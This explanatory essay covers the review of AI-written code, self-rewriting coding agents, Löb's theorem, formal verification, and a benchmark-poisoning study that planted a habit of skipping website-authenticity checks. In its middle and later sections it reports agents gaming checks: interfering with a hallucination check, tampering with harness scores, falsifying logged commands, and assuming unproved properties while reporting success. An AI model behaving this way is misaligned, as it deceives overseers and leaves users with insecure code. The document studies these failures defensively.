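In Chen and Stratton's November data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but humans still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 GitHub pull requests from coding agents according to who had reviewed them. According to thenote.app's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, usually one developer reads an agent's change and nobody else on the project sees it.

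Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk, low-impact changes go out without human review. The company tracks the defects that each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person has to review that engineer's work until their record improves. This system depends on the company sorting changes by risk correctly and finding defects soon enough to count them against the engineer responsible. Gill would send any change to payments or access rules to an engineer who knows that area, but a change like the printing feature could look low-risk.

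It is also unclear who answers for such a change. LeadDev asked respondents who would be accountable if one agent wrote the code, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it. Forty-eight percent chose the person who requested the change, and 14% chose the person who approved it.

Companies have a strong incentive to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review accelerates as fast as coding, the projected rise is 341.4%. Some managers already set targets for output. The chief technology officer of a software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer.

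A team can meet such a target by making review easier, with smaller changes and better tests, or by approving changes that nobody has understood. Woodruff warns that the two look identical on a manager's dashboard because the time to approval falls in both cases. Counting the defects that reach users would help tell them apart, but only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations do this.

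## What is different when an agent rewrites its own code?

A mistake in the agent's harness can affect everything the agent does afterwards, while a mistake in the file-sharing service affects only that service. Suppose the agent that added printing also maintains its own standing instructions. After several slow tasks, it adds a line telling itself not to repeat checks that exist elsewhere in the code. Its work gets faster and no test fails, but from then on it tends to leave out ownership checks in every project. If the company's AI reviewer uses the same instructions, it becomes less likely to object to the omissions. The agent also follows the faulty line the next time it edits its harness, including any part meant to catch such mistakes.

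The most cautious answer to this danger is to allow a rewrite only after proving that it will help.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. One component does the ordinary work, such as controlling a robot, while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms, statements that the machine may assume without proof. They describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its surroundings, and a utility function u, which measures how much reward it can expect in future. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

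u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching).

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so the machine won't make a rewrite for a small gain if that would prevent a larger one. The left-hand side includes everything the new version will do, so the proof also covers the effect on later rewrites. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

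The guarantee depends on the axioms and the utility function. If the utility function ignored document privacy, the machine might correctly prove that removing an ownership check was an improvement. Schmidhuber also acknowledges that the machine has to skip any improvement it cannot prove useful because its axioms are too weak or it runs out of time.

Some changes might be easy to prove beneficial, such as doubling the speed of a frequently used subroutine. But the useful changes to a coding agent are rarely of this kind. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool. Whether the tool helps depends on how the model was trained and what tasks it gets, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms, which nobody has, describing how the model's billions of parameters respond to the tool and what users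 will ask for.

### Why a system cannot simply trust its successor

A proof-based agent would face another obstacle even with perfect axioms. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains it using an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion if it comes with a valid proof, in a formal system T, that the suggestion is at least as good as the default. Otherwise, the agent takes the default.

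A person can see why this design is safe. The agent either takes the default or has a proof that its action is at least as good, and we believe that whatever T proves is true. Now suppose the suggestion is to replace the agent with a new version of the same design. The agent can't work out every action the new version will take, so it has to use the same general argument, including this step:

if T proves a statement φ, then φ is true.

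T cannot prove this for every φ unless T is inconsistent. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the step means that T never proves 0 = 1, and therefore that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem shows more generally that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. If T could prove the step for every φ, it would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. So an agent that reasons in T can't approve a successor just because the successor also reasons in T.

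The problem also arises outside formal logic, as Fallenstein and Soares show with an agent whose only goal is to press a button, no matter when. The agent reasons that it can wait, because its next version will either press the button or have a good argument that a later version will. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

Löb's theorem rules out blanket trust in a successor's reasoning, but it leaves room for several kinds of safety claim:

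- An agent can prove a particular fact about its successor's code. If every request for a file has to pass through one short function, a proof that this function checks ownership holds whatever the rest of the successor concludes.
- A system can trust a weaker one. Fallenstein and Soares describe a series in which T₇ can vouch for T₆, T₆ for T₅, and so on, but an agent that starts at T₇ can justify only seven rewrites this way.
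- Some claims can survive an unlimited number of rewrites. There is an infinite series of systems in which each one can vouch for the next, as long as the claim has the form "for every n, a certain condition holds" and a computer can check the condition for any given n. In a world that a computer could simulate, "up to step n, the agent has sent nobody another user's file" is such a condition.

Another approach is to restrict which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every self-modification carry a proof, which would help establish some properties of the whole system.

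The best-known self-rewriting coding agents don't use proofs, so Löb's theorem is not what makes them unsafe. They rely on test scores instead.

### Replacing the proof with a benchmark score

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent that has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The language model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites only the code around it. Each round works like this:

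1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A high score raises a version's chance of selection and having many working offspring lowers it, but every version keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which creates a new version.
4. The new version attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest versions attempt 200 in total.
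5. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The archive keeps weaker versions because a later change may build on them. In the line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, a new version twice scored lower than its parent before scores improved again. The agents can't edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

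Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took about two weeks, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The improved agent replaced specific pieces of text instead of whole files, made several attempts at a task, and had another model choose the best one. These changes also helped when the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the rounds. With that model, the original agent scored 19.0% and the improved one 59.5%.

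Other self-rewriting systems have reached higher scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) summarises several of them, including the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which appeared at about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine and always builds on its best version so far. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) changed how the system chooses parents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent compare several attempts, such as its own failure at a task and another version's success, before editing itself.

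| System | Benchmark | Starting score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SICA | SWE-bench subset | 17% | 53% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 60 SWE-bench tasks | – | 56.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 60 SWE-bench tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 60 Polyglot tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The methods can't be ranked by their final scores because the systems used different models and tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine's ten-point gain on SWE-bench also came from solving only six more tasks out of 60. But its improvements carried over to other benchmarks. The version that improved itself on Polyglot scored 26.7% on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 16.7% for the original agent.

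Darzi and colleagues measured gains more strictly, on tasks that were not used to select the agent. With their best method, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score on Polyglot rose from 57.4% to 65.2%, and GPT-4o's from 22.0% to 28.4%. Self-rewriting can make agents better at programming, though the gains vary a lot.

### Why a higher score is not evidence of safety

Selection by score can remove protections even when the agent intends no harm, because it preserves only what contributes to the score. If an edit removes a protection that the benchmark doesn't test, the new version scores the same and can become a parent. If the protection lowers the score, perhaps because it makes the agent slower or stops it from finishing some tasks, versions without it have an advantage.

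Suppose 1% of accepted edits remove some protection that the benchmark doesn't measure. Over 50 successive accepted edits, the chance of losing at least one protection is about 39%, if the edits are independent. Every later version of the agent then inherits the loss unless another edit happens to restore the protection.

Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code could amplify unwanted behaviour over generations, and describe benchmark gains as "necessary but insufficient". They ran their agents in isolated environments, monitored the code changes, and found no harmful or malicious behaviour. But in a side experiment meant to reduce the agent's false statements, one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by interfering with the check instead of fixing the problem.

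Liu and colleagues did not run a dedicated safety audit of their improved agents, and they note that a bad self-edit can persist in an agent's descendants. A high benchmark score also doesn't reliably identify the best agent to modify next. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement.

### Thompson's compiler and the poisoned benchmark

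A self-rewriting program can also pass on a flaw that somebody planted. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the classic example in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler is a program, and programmers usually compile each new version with the previous one. Thompson's compiler had two hidden additions. One inserted a backdoor whenever the compiler processed the login program. The other put both additions into the new compiler whenever the compiler processed its own source code.

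Once such a compiler exists, the attacker can remove the additions from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will then find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the tampered compiler will produce another tampered compiler. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied whether a coding agent could pass on a flaw to its successors in a similar way. Their attacker can change only the benchmark that the agent uses to improve itself, not the agent or its model. They tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also rewrite its own process for making improvements.

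The tampered benchmark rewarded code that skipped a standard check that a program has reached the genuine website. Without this check, an attacker on the network can pose as the site and read or alter what the program sends. The program still works normally when no attacker is present, so functional tests don't reveal that the check is missing.

After each agent had gone through several rounds of self-improvement, Roesner and Kohno gave it ten ordinary tasks, three times each. None of the tasks required the agent to skip the check.

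| Agent and model | Runs | Flawed solutions in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| Modified Darwin Gödel Machine, gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 of 30 |
| Modified Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0 of 30 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 30 of 30 |

Agents that had improved themselves on a clean version of the benchmark wrote no flawed solutions, so the tampering caused the flaws. SICA and Hyperagents had added the bad habit to their own instructions, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had built a tool that produced the flawed code. On tasks where contacting a website was a minor step, such as installing a software package, the affected agents still wrote 10 to 15 flawed solutions in 15 attempts.

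SICA has a committee of three AI reviewers that examines every proposed self-edit, and the committee approved the harmful instructions. With Qwen, all three reviewers treated the instructions as a way to improve the benchmark score. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent identified the practice as insecure and proposed limiting it, but the committee asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed.

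### Clean benchmarks did not remove the habit

Roesner and Kohno then took one affected agent of each kind and let it go on improving itself for several more rounds on other benchmarks. They counted flawed solutions on the same ordinary tasks as before:

| Benchmark in the later rounds | Modified Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version of the tampered benchmark | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
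| General security benchmark, with a task on this check added | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Benchmark designed to remove this flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The clean benchmark had no effect because code without the check still passed its tests. The added security task had little effect because its wording often didn't trigger the habit, so the agents could pass it about half the time without changing. Only a benchmark designed for this flaw helped much. Even then, the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its flawed tool alongside a new safe one, SICA kept a milder version of the instruction, and only Hyperagents deleted the instruction. A defender who didn't know which flaw to look for could have run many clean rounds and wrongly concluded that the agent was safe.

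### When the attack failed

The attack didn't work on the original Darwin Gödel Machine, so Roesner and Kohno had to change one of the agent's internal prompts to study it further. The original prompt tells the agent to look for general improvements to how it works rather than fixes for particular tasks. The designers included this instruction to keep the agent from tailoring itself to the benchmark, but it also protected the agent from this attack.

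The model mattered too. In one run, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that produced flawed code by default but never used the tool. In the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 built tools that left the check on by default, but the same model adopted the bad habit in SICA and Hyperagents. Roesner and Kohno changed several things between these systems, so they can't say which difference was responsible.

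Some flaws also spread less easily. Attempts to teach the agents to plant a back door mostly failed, because the models treated it as specific to the benchmark tasks. Early attempts to teach them to leave out access checks, the flaw in the printing feature, also failed. A benchmark that encouraged agents to accept data without verifying its digital signature had mixed results. The modified Darwin Gödel Machine produced 43 flawed solutions out of 48, Hyperagents produced 35 and SICA produced 15.

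The tampered benchmarks contained only tampered tasks, so the experiments don't show whether a few bad tasks in a large benchmark would have the same effect. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the results show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

The failures suggest some defences. Developers can tell the agent to seek general improvements and can add their own security tests to any outside benchmark. People or ordinary security tools can also inspect the improved agent. Flaws like those in these experiments should be easier to find than Thompson's additions because the bad instructions were in plain text, though a subtler flaw could be harder to spot.

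Roesner and Kohno also added a security reviewer to SICA's committee. In the first round, the reviewer accepted the argument that the agent needed to skip the check to pass the benchmark, and half of the resulting solutions were flawed. In the next round, the reviewer objected, and all the solutions were safe. They suggest giving a security reviewer a veto that doesn't depend on the benchmark score.

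A benchmark built in good faith can still reward the wrong thing. While preparing the experiments, Roesner and Kohno saw that Hyperagents left the answers to some tasks in the project's saved history, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and used them. They fixed the leak before running the main tests. Otherwise, the system could have selected versions that were good at finding leaked answers instead of solving the tasks.

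### Could a second agent expose a hidden flaw?

Thompson's attack has a known countermeasure, which David A. Wheeler described in a 2005 paper on "diverse double-compiling". Suppose a company has the source code S of a compiler and a ready-to-run compiler A that supposedly came from it. To check A, the company also needs an independent compiler, B:

1. It compiles S with B. The resulting compiler should behave as S prescribes, although its machine instructions will probably differ from A's.
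2. It uses this new compiler to compile S again.
3. It compiles S with A and compares the two results bit by bit.

If A adds nothing beyond what its source specifies, both compilers in the last two steps implement the same source and should produce identical files. If A does add something to its successors, the files will differ unless B adds the same thing. The method requires compilers that always produce the same output from the same input. Matching files show only that A corresponds to S, so somebody still has to check that S is harmless.

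This exact comparison doesn't work for coding agents. Two agents given the same request can write different programs that are both correct, so a difference wouldn't prove tampering. Removing the randomness from a model would make its output repeatable, but it wouldn't make another model write the same program. An agent also has no readable source that fully defines its behaviour, because much of that behaviour comes from parameters set during training.

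A company can still give the original agent and its rewritten version the same tasks and investigate any differences in behaviour. In Roesner and Kohno's tests with incidental web requests, the original agents wrote no flawed solutions, while the affected ones wrote mostly flawed solutions. The contrast would have been obvious, but only if somebody had included such tasks and looked for the missing check. The company could also compare the results with those of another company's agent, but that agent might make the same mistake, as different companies' agents often did in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment.

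Wheeler's method remains useful for the ordinary software an agent runs on. It can help show that a compiler hasn't added anything to the harness, but not that the agent's edits to the harness were good.

### How small edits add up to weaker checks

A harness can lose its protections without an attacker or any single alarming change. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, call this "progressive envelope degradation". In their hypothetical example, an agent first edits a test to accept incomplete output, later gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off the requirement that a person approve the tool's actions.

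Each edit could have a sensible reason. The test may have been too strict, the tool may need to save its results, and people may have been approving every request anyway. But together, the edits let the agent write incomplete or faulty files without a test or a person stopping it. A reviewer who sees only the last edit may not know that the test is now weaker.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a large decline. Suppose a set of checks catches 80% of faults, and each edit cuts that share by 2% of its current value. The first edit lowers it to 78.4%, a drop few teams would notice. After 20 edits, the checks catch about 53% of faults, and the share they miss has more than doubled, from 20% to 47%. Comparing the latest checks with the original ones would reveal the decline.

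Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for this kind of accumulation in published records of real self-improvement runs. They defined tampering as an edit that breaks a rule about how the harness should run, measure, select or record agents, whatever the reason for it. Such an edit could, for example, replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the result is saved. Their AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, reported at least one tampering edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6% of Hyperagents' rounds. The final best agents still carried an average of 3.5 of these edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in Hyperagents. Some dated from the first ten rounds and had survived for dozens more.

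These figures are uncertain because people checked only a sample of the auditor's findings. In a test with planted edits, Luna located 74.9% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a round of ten harmless edits would have about a 48% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The planted harmless edits closely resembled the harmful ones, though, so ordinary edits might cause fewer false alarms. The same auditor flagged only 18.3% of rounds in AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, so it did not flag everything.

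An agent that edits its harness may also affect the records people would use to trace the decline. Gertler and colleagues describe an investigation into a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents under evaluation had shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. The investigators found such falsifications, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They found no case in which an agent had successfully altered older entries.

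*Self-Harness* (2026) describes a more limited form of self-improvement, in which the agent may edit only certain parts of its harness. The system accepts only edits that pass regression tests, and the agent can't change the evaluator. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) likewise recommends keeping evaluators, audit logs and permission limits where the agent can't change them. But retraining the model can make even unchanged checks less effective, because the new model may fail in ways they don't cover.

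## Could mathematical proof replace testing?

A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover every input. Formal verification means proving that a program satisfies a mathematical specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. It could remove much of the doubt about an agent's changes, but only for properties that somebody has specified.

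Suppose the file-sharing service uses this function to list a user's private documents:

```python
def list_documents(user, docs):
    result = []
    for doc in docs:
        if doc.owner == user:
            result.append(doc)
    return result
```

The specification has one rule: every document in `result` belongs to `user`. The proof follows the loop:

1. Before the loop starts, `result` is empty, so nothing in it breaks the rule.
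2. If `result` satisfies the rule before a pass through the loop, it still does afterwards, because the pass adds a document only if the user owns it.
3. So `result` satisfies the rule after the last pass, however many documents there are.

Tests might try lists of zero, one and a thousand documents, but the proof covers every list and every user. If an agent deleted the `if`, step 2 would fail, so the company would find out even without a test that used another user's document.

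That rule alone is an incomplete specification, because a function that always returns an empty list also satisfies it. A second rule could require `result` to contain every document in `docs` that the user owns. A function that satisfies both rules could still list a document twice.

In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, programmers write such rules next to the code as "postconditions", and an automatic solver tries to prove them. In proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or an AI usually writes the proof and the computer checks it.

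### Why it doesn't matter who wrote the proof

Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can take great skill. The proof assistant Coq builds a full record of each proof, and a small program re-checks it, as Xavier Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. An agent can therefore write both the code and the proof, and the company has to trust only the checker and the specification. If the agent has misunderstood its own code, the proof will contain a step that doesn't follow, and the checker will reject it. The checker only applies fixed rules of logic, so it can't share the agent's misunderstanding as a second AI reviewer might.

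Löb's theorem doesn't stand in the way, because it limits blanket trust in another system's reasoning, not the checking of a particular proof.

A bug in the checker could still let a false proof through. One defence is to use several checkers. A June presentation from Lean (2026) lists four separately written checkers for Lean, and anyone can add another.

Automatic solvers are harder to trust because they are much larger. When a solver finds a way to break a rule, it can show the example, but when it reports that none exists, there is nothing to inspect. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build small, proved programs that check a solver's reasoning step by step. The project found faults in three proof checkers and five solvers that could make them accept something false. One of the solvers was Z3, which Dafny and Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, both rely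 on.

### What seL4 and CompCert proved, and at what cost

An operating-system kernel controls the computer's memory and decides what each program may access, so a flaw in it can expose everything else. seL4 is a deliberately small kernel. In 2009, its developers finished proving that its C code does only what a shorter, more abstract specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

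According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the assembly and the code that starts the kernel. It took 200,000 lines of proof script, including general-purpose libraries, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. At that ratio, a million-line codebase would need about 27 million lines of proof. The project took about 25 person-years, including about 20 for the proof and about two for writing the kernel.

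Student projects and work on a version for another processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code. Verification then turned up another 144. Many were simple typing errors or misreadings of the specification.

For an agent that changes code constantly, the cost of redoing the proof matters more than the cost of the first one. The seL4 team had no systematic measurements, but gave these examples:

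| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to redo the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | small | low, roughly proportional to the change |
| A system call combining existing ones | one day to design and code | less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months to design and code | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | under 5% of the code | about one person-year |

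The last change was small but took a lot of work because it broke rules that the rest of the proof depended on. The kernel had tightly controlled when it created and deleted permissions, and now it had to do both while passing messages. But the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code.

The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler and the hardware worked correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes later proofs that the compiled machine code matches the C code and that the kernel enforces its access rules. The proofs have kept growing, and *PROMISE* (2026) counted about 66,900 theorems and similar statements in 2,016 files.

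CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, addresses the compiler problem in general. Leroy's team proved that if a C program never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, the compiled program behaves the same way. The project took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of those lines and the proof 76%, or more than five lines of proof for each line of algorithm.

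CompCert also shows how to use code that nobody has proved correct. A compiler has to fit a program's variables into a few fast storage slots in the processor, called registers. CompCert uses unproved code to assign variables to registers, and a small proved program then checks that no two variables occupy the same register at the same time. If the check fails, compilation stops. Similarly, a company could have a proved checker accept or reject each change a coding agent proposes.

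But the theorem covers only behaviour defined as observable, mainly a program's input and output and whether it finishes. It does not cover whether a secret key remains in memory, so it would not rule out the deletion of `key = 0` described earlier.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No automatic tool can correctly decide, for every program, whether it ever shows users each other's documents. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The same limit applies to any other property of a program's behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do.

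To see why, take any program P that has no access to the documents, and write a new program that runs P and then sends Alice's document to Bob. The new program breaks the rule if and only if P finishes. A tool that could always detect such violations could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as those for seL4 and CompCert. It also doesn't rule out a tool that sometimes fails to reach an answer. A company can reject every change that comes without a valid proof, though it will also reject some safe ones. Programmers and agents can also choose code that is easy to verify, since they don't have to deal with every possible program.

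### How far has AI lowered the cost?

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs since late 2025. In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reported that language models could write code and a proof for 82.2% of its specifications in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. *AlgoVeri* (2026) gave models the same tasks in all three languages and still found Dafny the easiest, so the tools account for some of the difference. By 2026, *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a tutorial for F*, another verification language, reported that agents could write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs.

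Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) report the most complete success in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They asked Claude Code to prove the lemmas (intermediate results) in Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. A single Iris lemma can take an expert days to prove. The agent had up to 30 attempts at each proof and received Coq's error after each failure. Without human help, it proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's core and another 217 about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier AI systems had proved about 12% to 48% of the theorems in other collections.

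Most of these lemmas already had published proofs, which the model may have seen in training. Kan and colleagues also tested the agent on 72 lemmas that nobody had yet translated from Coq to Lean, and it proved all of those too.

Agents can also write new software along with its proofs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how agents wrote most of a 77,700-line collection of security software, including encryption and secure messaging, in SPARK, a language for critical systems. A person directed the agents and reviewed their work but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. One encryption component took about six hours of supervision, while a similar one took a junior developer about six weeks. After counting other supervision, Philipp estimates that using agents cut the human time needed by a factor of roughly 20 to 40, but this estimate rests on that single comparison.

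Philipp's agents proved that simpler components, such as the AES encryption standard, compute the right results. For most of the collection, including the newer encryption methods and all the network protocols, they proved only that the code has no errors such as reading outside an array.

The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* reports that AI companies use Lean to check their models' proofs of previously unsolved problems. OpenAI released ten such advances together. These models can clearly follow long and difficult arguments. But an open problem in mathematics usually comes with an agreed statement of what to prove, which a request for a print button lacks.

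Proving a whole codebase correct is harder than proving a single theorem. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 software projects in Lean with 2,705 specifications. In the main version, the agent has 90 minutes to write the missing code and prove every specification. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight. The unproved specifications often depended on facts about the whole project that the agent had not found. More time might have helped, since the Claude models were still writing proofs when the 90 minutes ended.

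In February 2026, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, pointed out in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, but that AI could not yet prove the compiler correct.

### Do proofs survive changes to the code?

Even a harmless change to the code can break a proof. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) restructured small Lean programs that had valid proofs, without changing what the programs did. A typical change moved a function's code into a new helper function, much as the agent did when it created `load_pdf`. Only 4.3% of the proofs supplied with the benchmark still worked afterwards, compared with 13% to 27% of proofs written by three specialised AI models.

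Most of the repairs were simple, though. Changing one name in the proof fixed 51 of 54 eligible failures among the supplied proofs and 58 of 85 among the AI-written ones. An agent could make many such repairs itself.

Changes in behaviour take more work. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes one involving a garbage collector, the part of a system that frees memory a program no longer needs. The old proof did not cover updates that make an older object point to a younger one. OpenAI's Codex helped repair the proof under human supervision. Ye and colleagues leave incremental maintenance to future benchmarks, so their results don't show whether agents can keep a large project verified over hundreds of changes.

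A broken proof is still a safer failure than a missing test, because it blocks the change until someone resolves the problem. If the specification stays fixed and the checker works, no change can silently break a proved property, so the probability p of unnoticed damage to these properties would be almost zero, however many changes the agent made. The main risk is then that the specification is wrong, or that the agent weakens it to make the proof work.

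### Proving the wrong thing

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a weak specification. A function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A function that always returns 0 can therefore be proved to meet the specification, even though it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

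A program can also pass verification with almost nothing specified. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of small problems, Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what must be true when the program finishes. For those programs, the verifier checked basic properties, such as whether the program always finishes, but not whether its answers were right. The agent had not cheated, because the method's prompt didn't ask for postconditions, but reading "99.1% verified" as "99.1% correct" would still be a serious mistake.

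Writing a good specification for a change to a real codebase is much harder. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, wrote formal specifications for 500 SWE-bench issues, using AI agents that could see the developers' fixes. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 different kinds of help:

| What the agent had | Issues solved, according to hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue and the codebase | 85.0% |
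| Also a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue, the codebase and the places to change | 88.2% |
| Also a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three verification tools. A correct specification helped the agent a lot, but one it wrote itself didn't help. When the researchers asked the agent only for specifications, 56% passed an audit by other AI agents. The rest usually failed because they covered only some of the required behaviour. An agent that has overlooked the ownership check on printing could easily leave it out of the specification too, and then prove only that its code meets that incomplete specification.

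The same experiment also confirmed that tests miss a lot. An AI auditor looked for inputs on which the agent's patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. After the audit, the share of issues solved without help fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. The hidden tests had detected none of the differences it found, though some might not matter to users.

A more serious example comes from SSH, a standard for secure connections in which both computers calculate their encryption keys by combining four values in a fixed order. Philipp's agent swapped two of the values. Every proof still succeeded, because nobody had included the order in the specification being proved, and the connection appeared to work until the first encrypted message. The error appeared only because Philipp had tested the program against OpenSSH, which other people had written. Two copies of the agent's program would have made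 the same swap and communicated without error.

Agents may also avoid proving what they were asked to prove. When Philipp's agent could not prove some required properties, it set the verifier to assume they were true and reported success. A human reviewer noticed. After Philipp banned such assumptions, the agent instead excluded parts of the code from verification, which the tool allows for legitimate reasons. In Vero, the grader rejected some of GPT-5.5's proofs for similar tricks.

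One remedy is to freeze the specification after people have approved it. In the *Zero-Trust* project, the software blocked agents from editing approved specifications. When Philipp tested the project's defences with planted faults, the proved checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the rules on agents had six gaps, which Philipp then fixed. Freezing also preserves any mistakes the reviewers missed. Ye and colleagues found several errors in Vero's specifications and reference code even after people had reviewed them.

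### What the proof leaves out

A proof describes a mathematical model of the system, and attackers can exploit anything the model omits, which often includes timing. Proving that each result is correct doesn't rule out timing leaks, because their absence is a hyperproperty, meaning that it depends on how multiple runs of the program compare. Philipp checked for timing leaks with measurement tools and describes the result as validated, not proved.

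The proof may also not cover other parts of the system. Philipp's software gets its random numbers from Linux and uses an unverified compiler. seL4's original proof relied on testing for some hardware operations. When the seL4 Foundation announced a proof that the kernel keeps programs' data confidential on 64-bit Arm processors, the result came with a list of assumptions.

For most companies, the larger obstacle is existing code that has no formal specification. A new function usually calls many old ones, and proving them all correct would be impractical. Ma and colleagues therefore wrote short descriptions of what the old functions do and tested these descriptions on many inputs. The proofs of the new code assume the descriptions are true. If one is false for an input that nobody tried, the new code can fail despite its proof.

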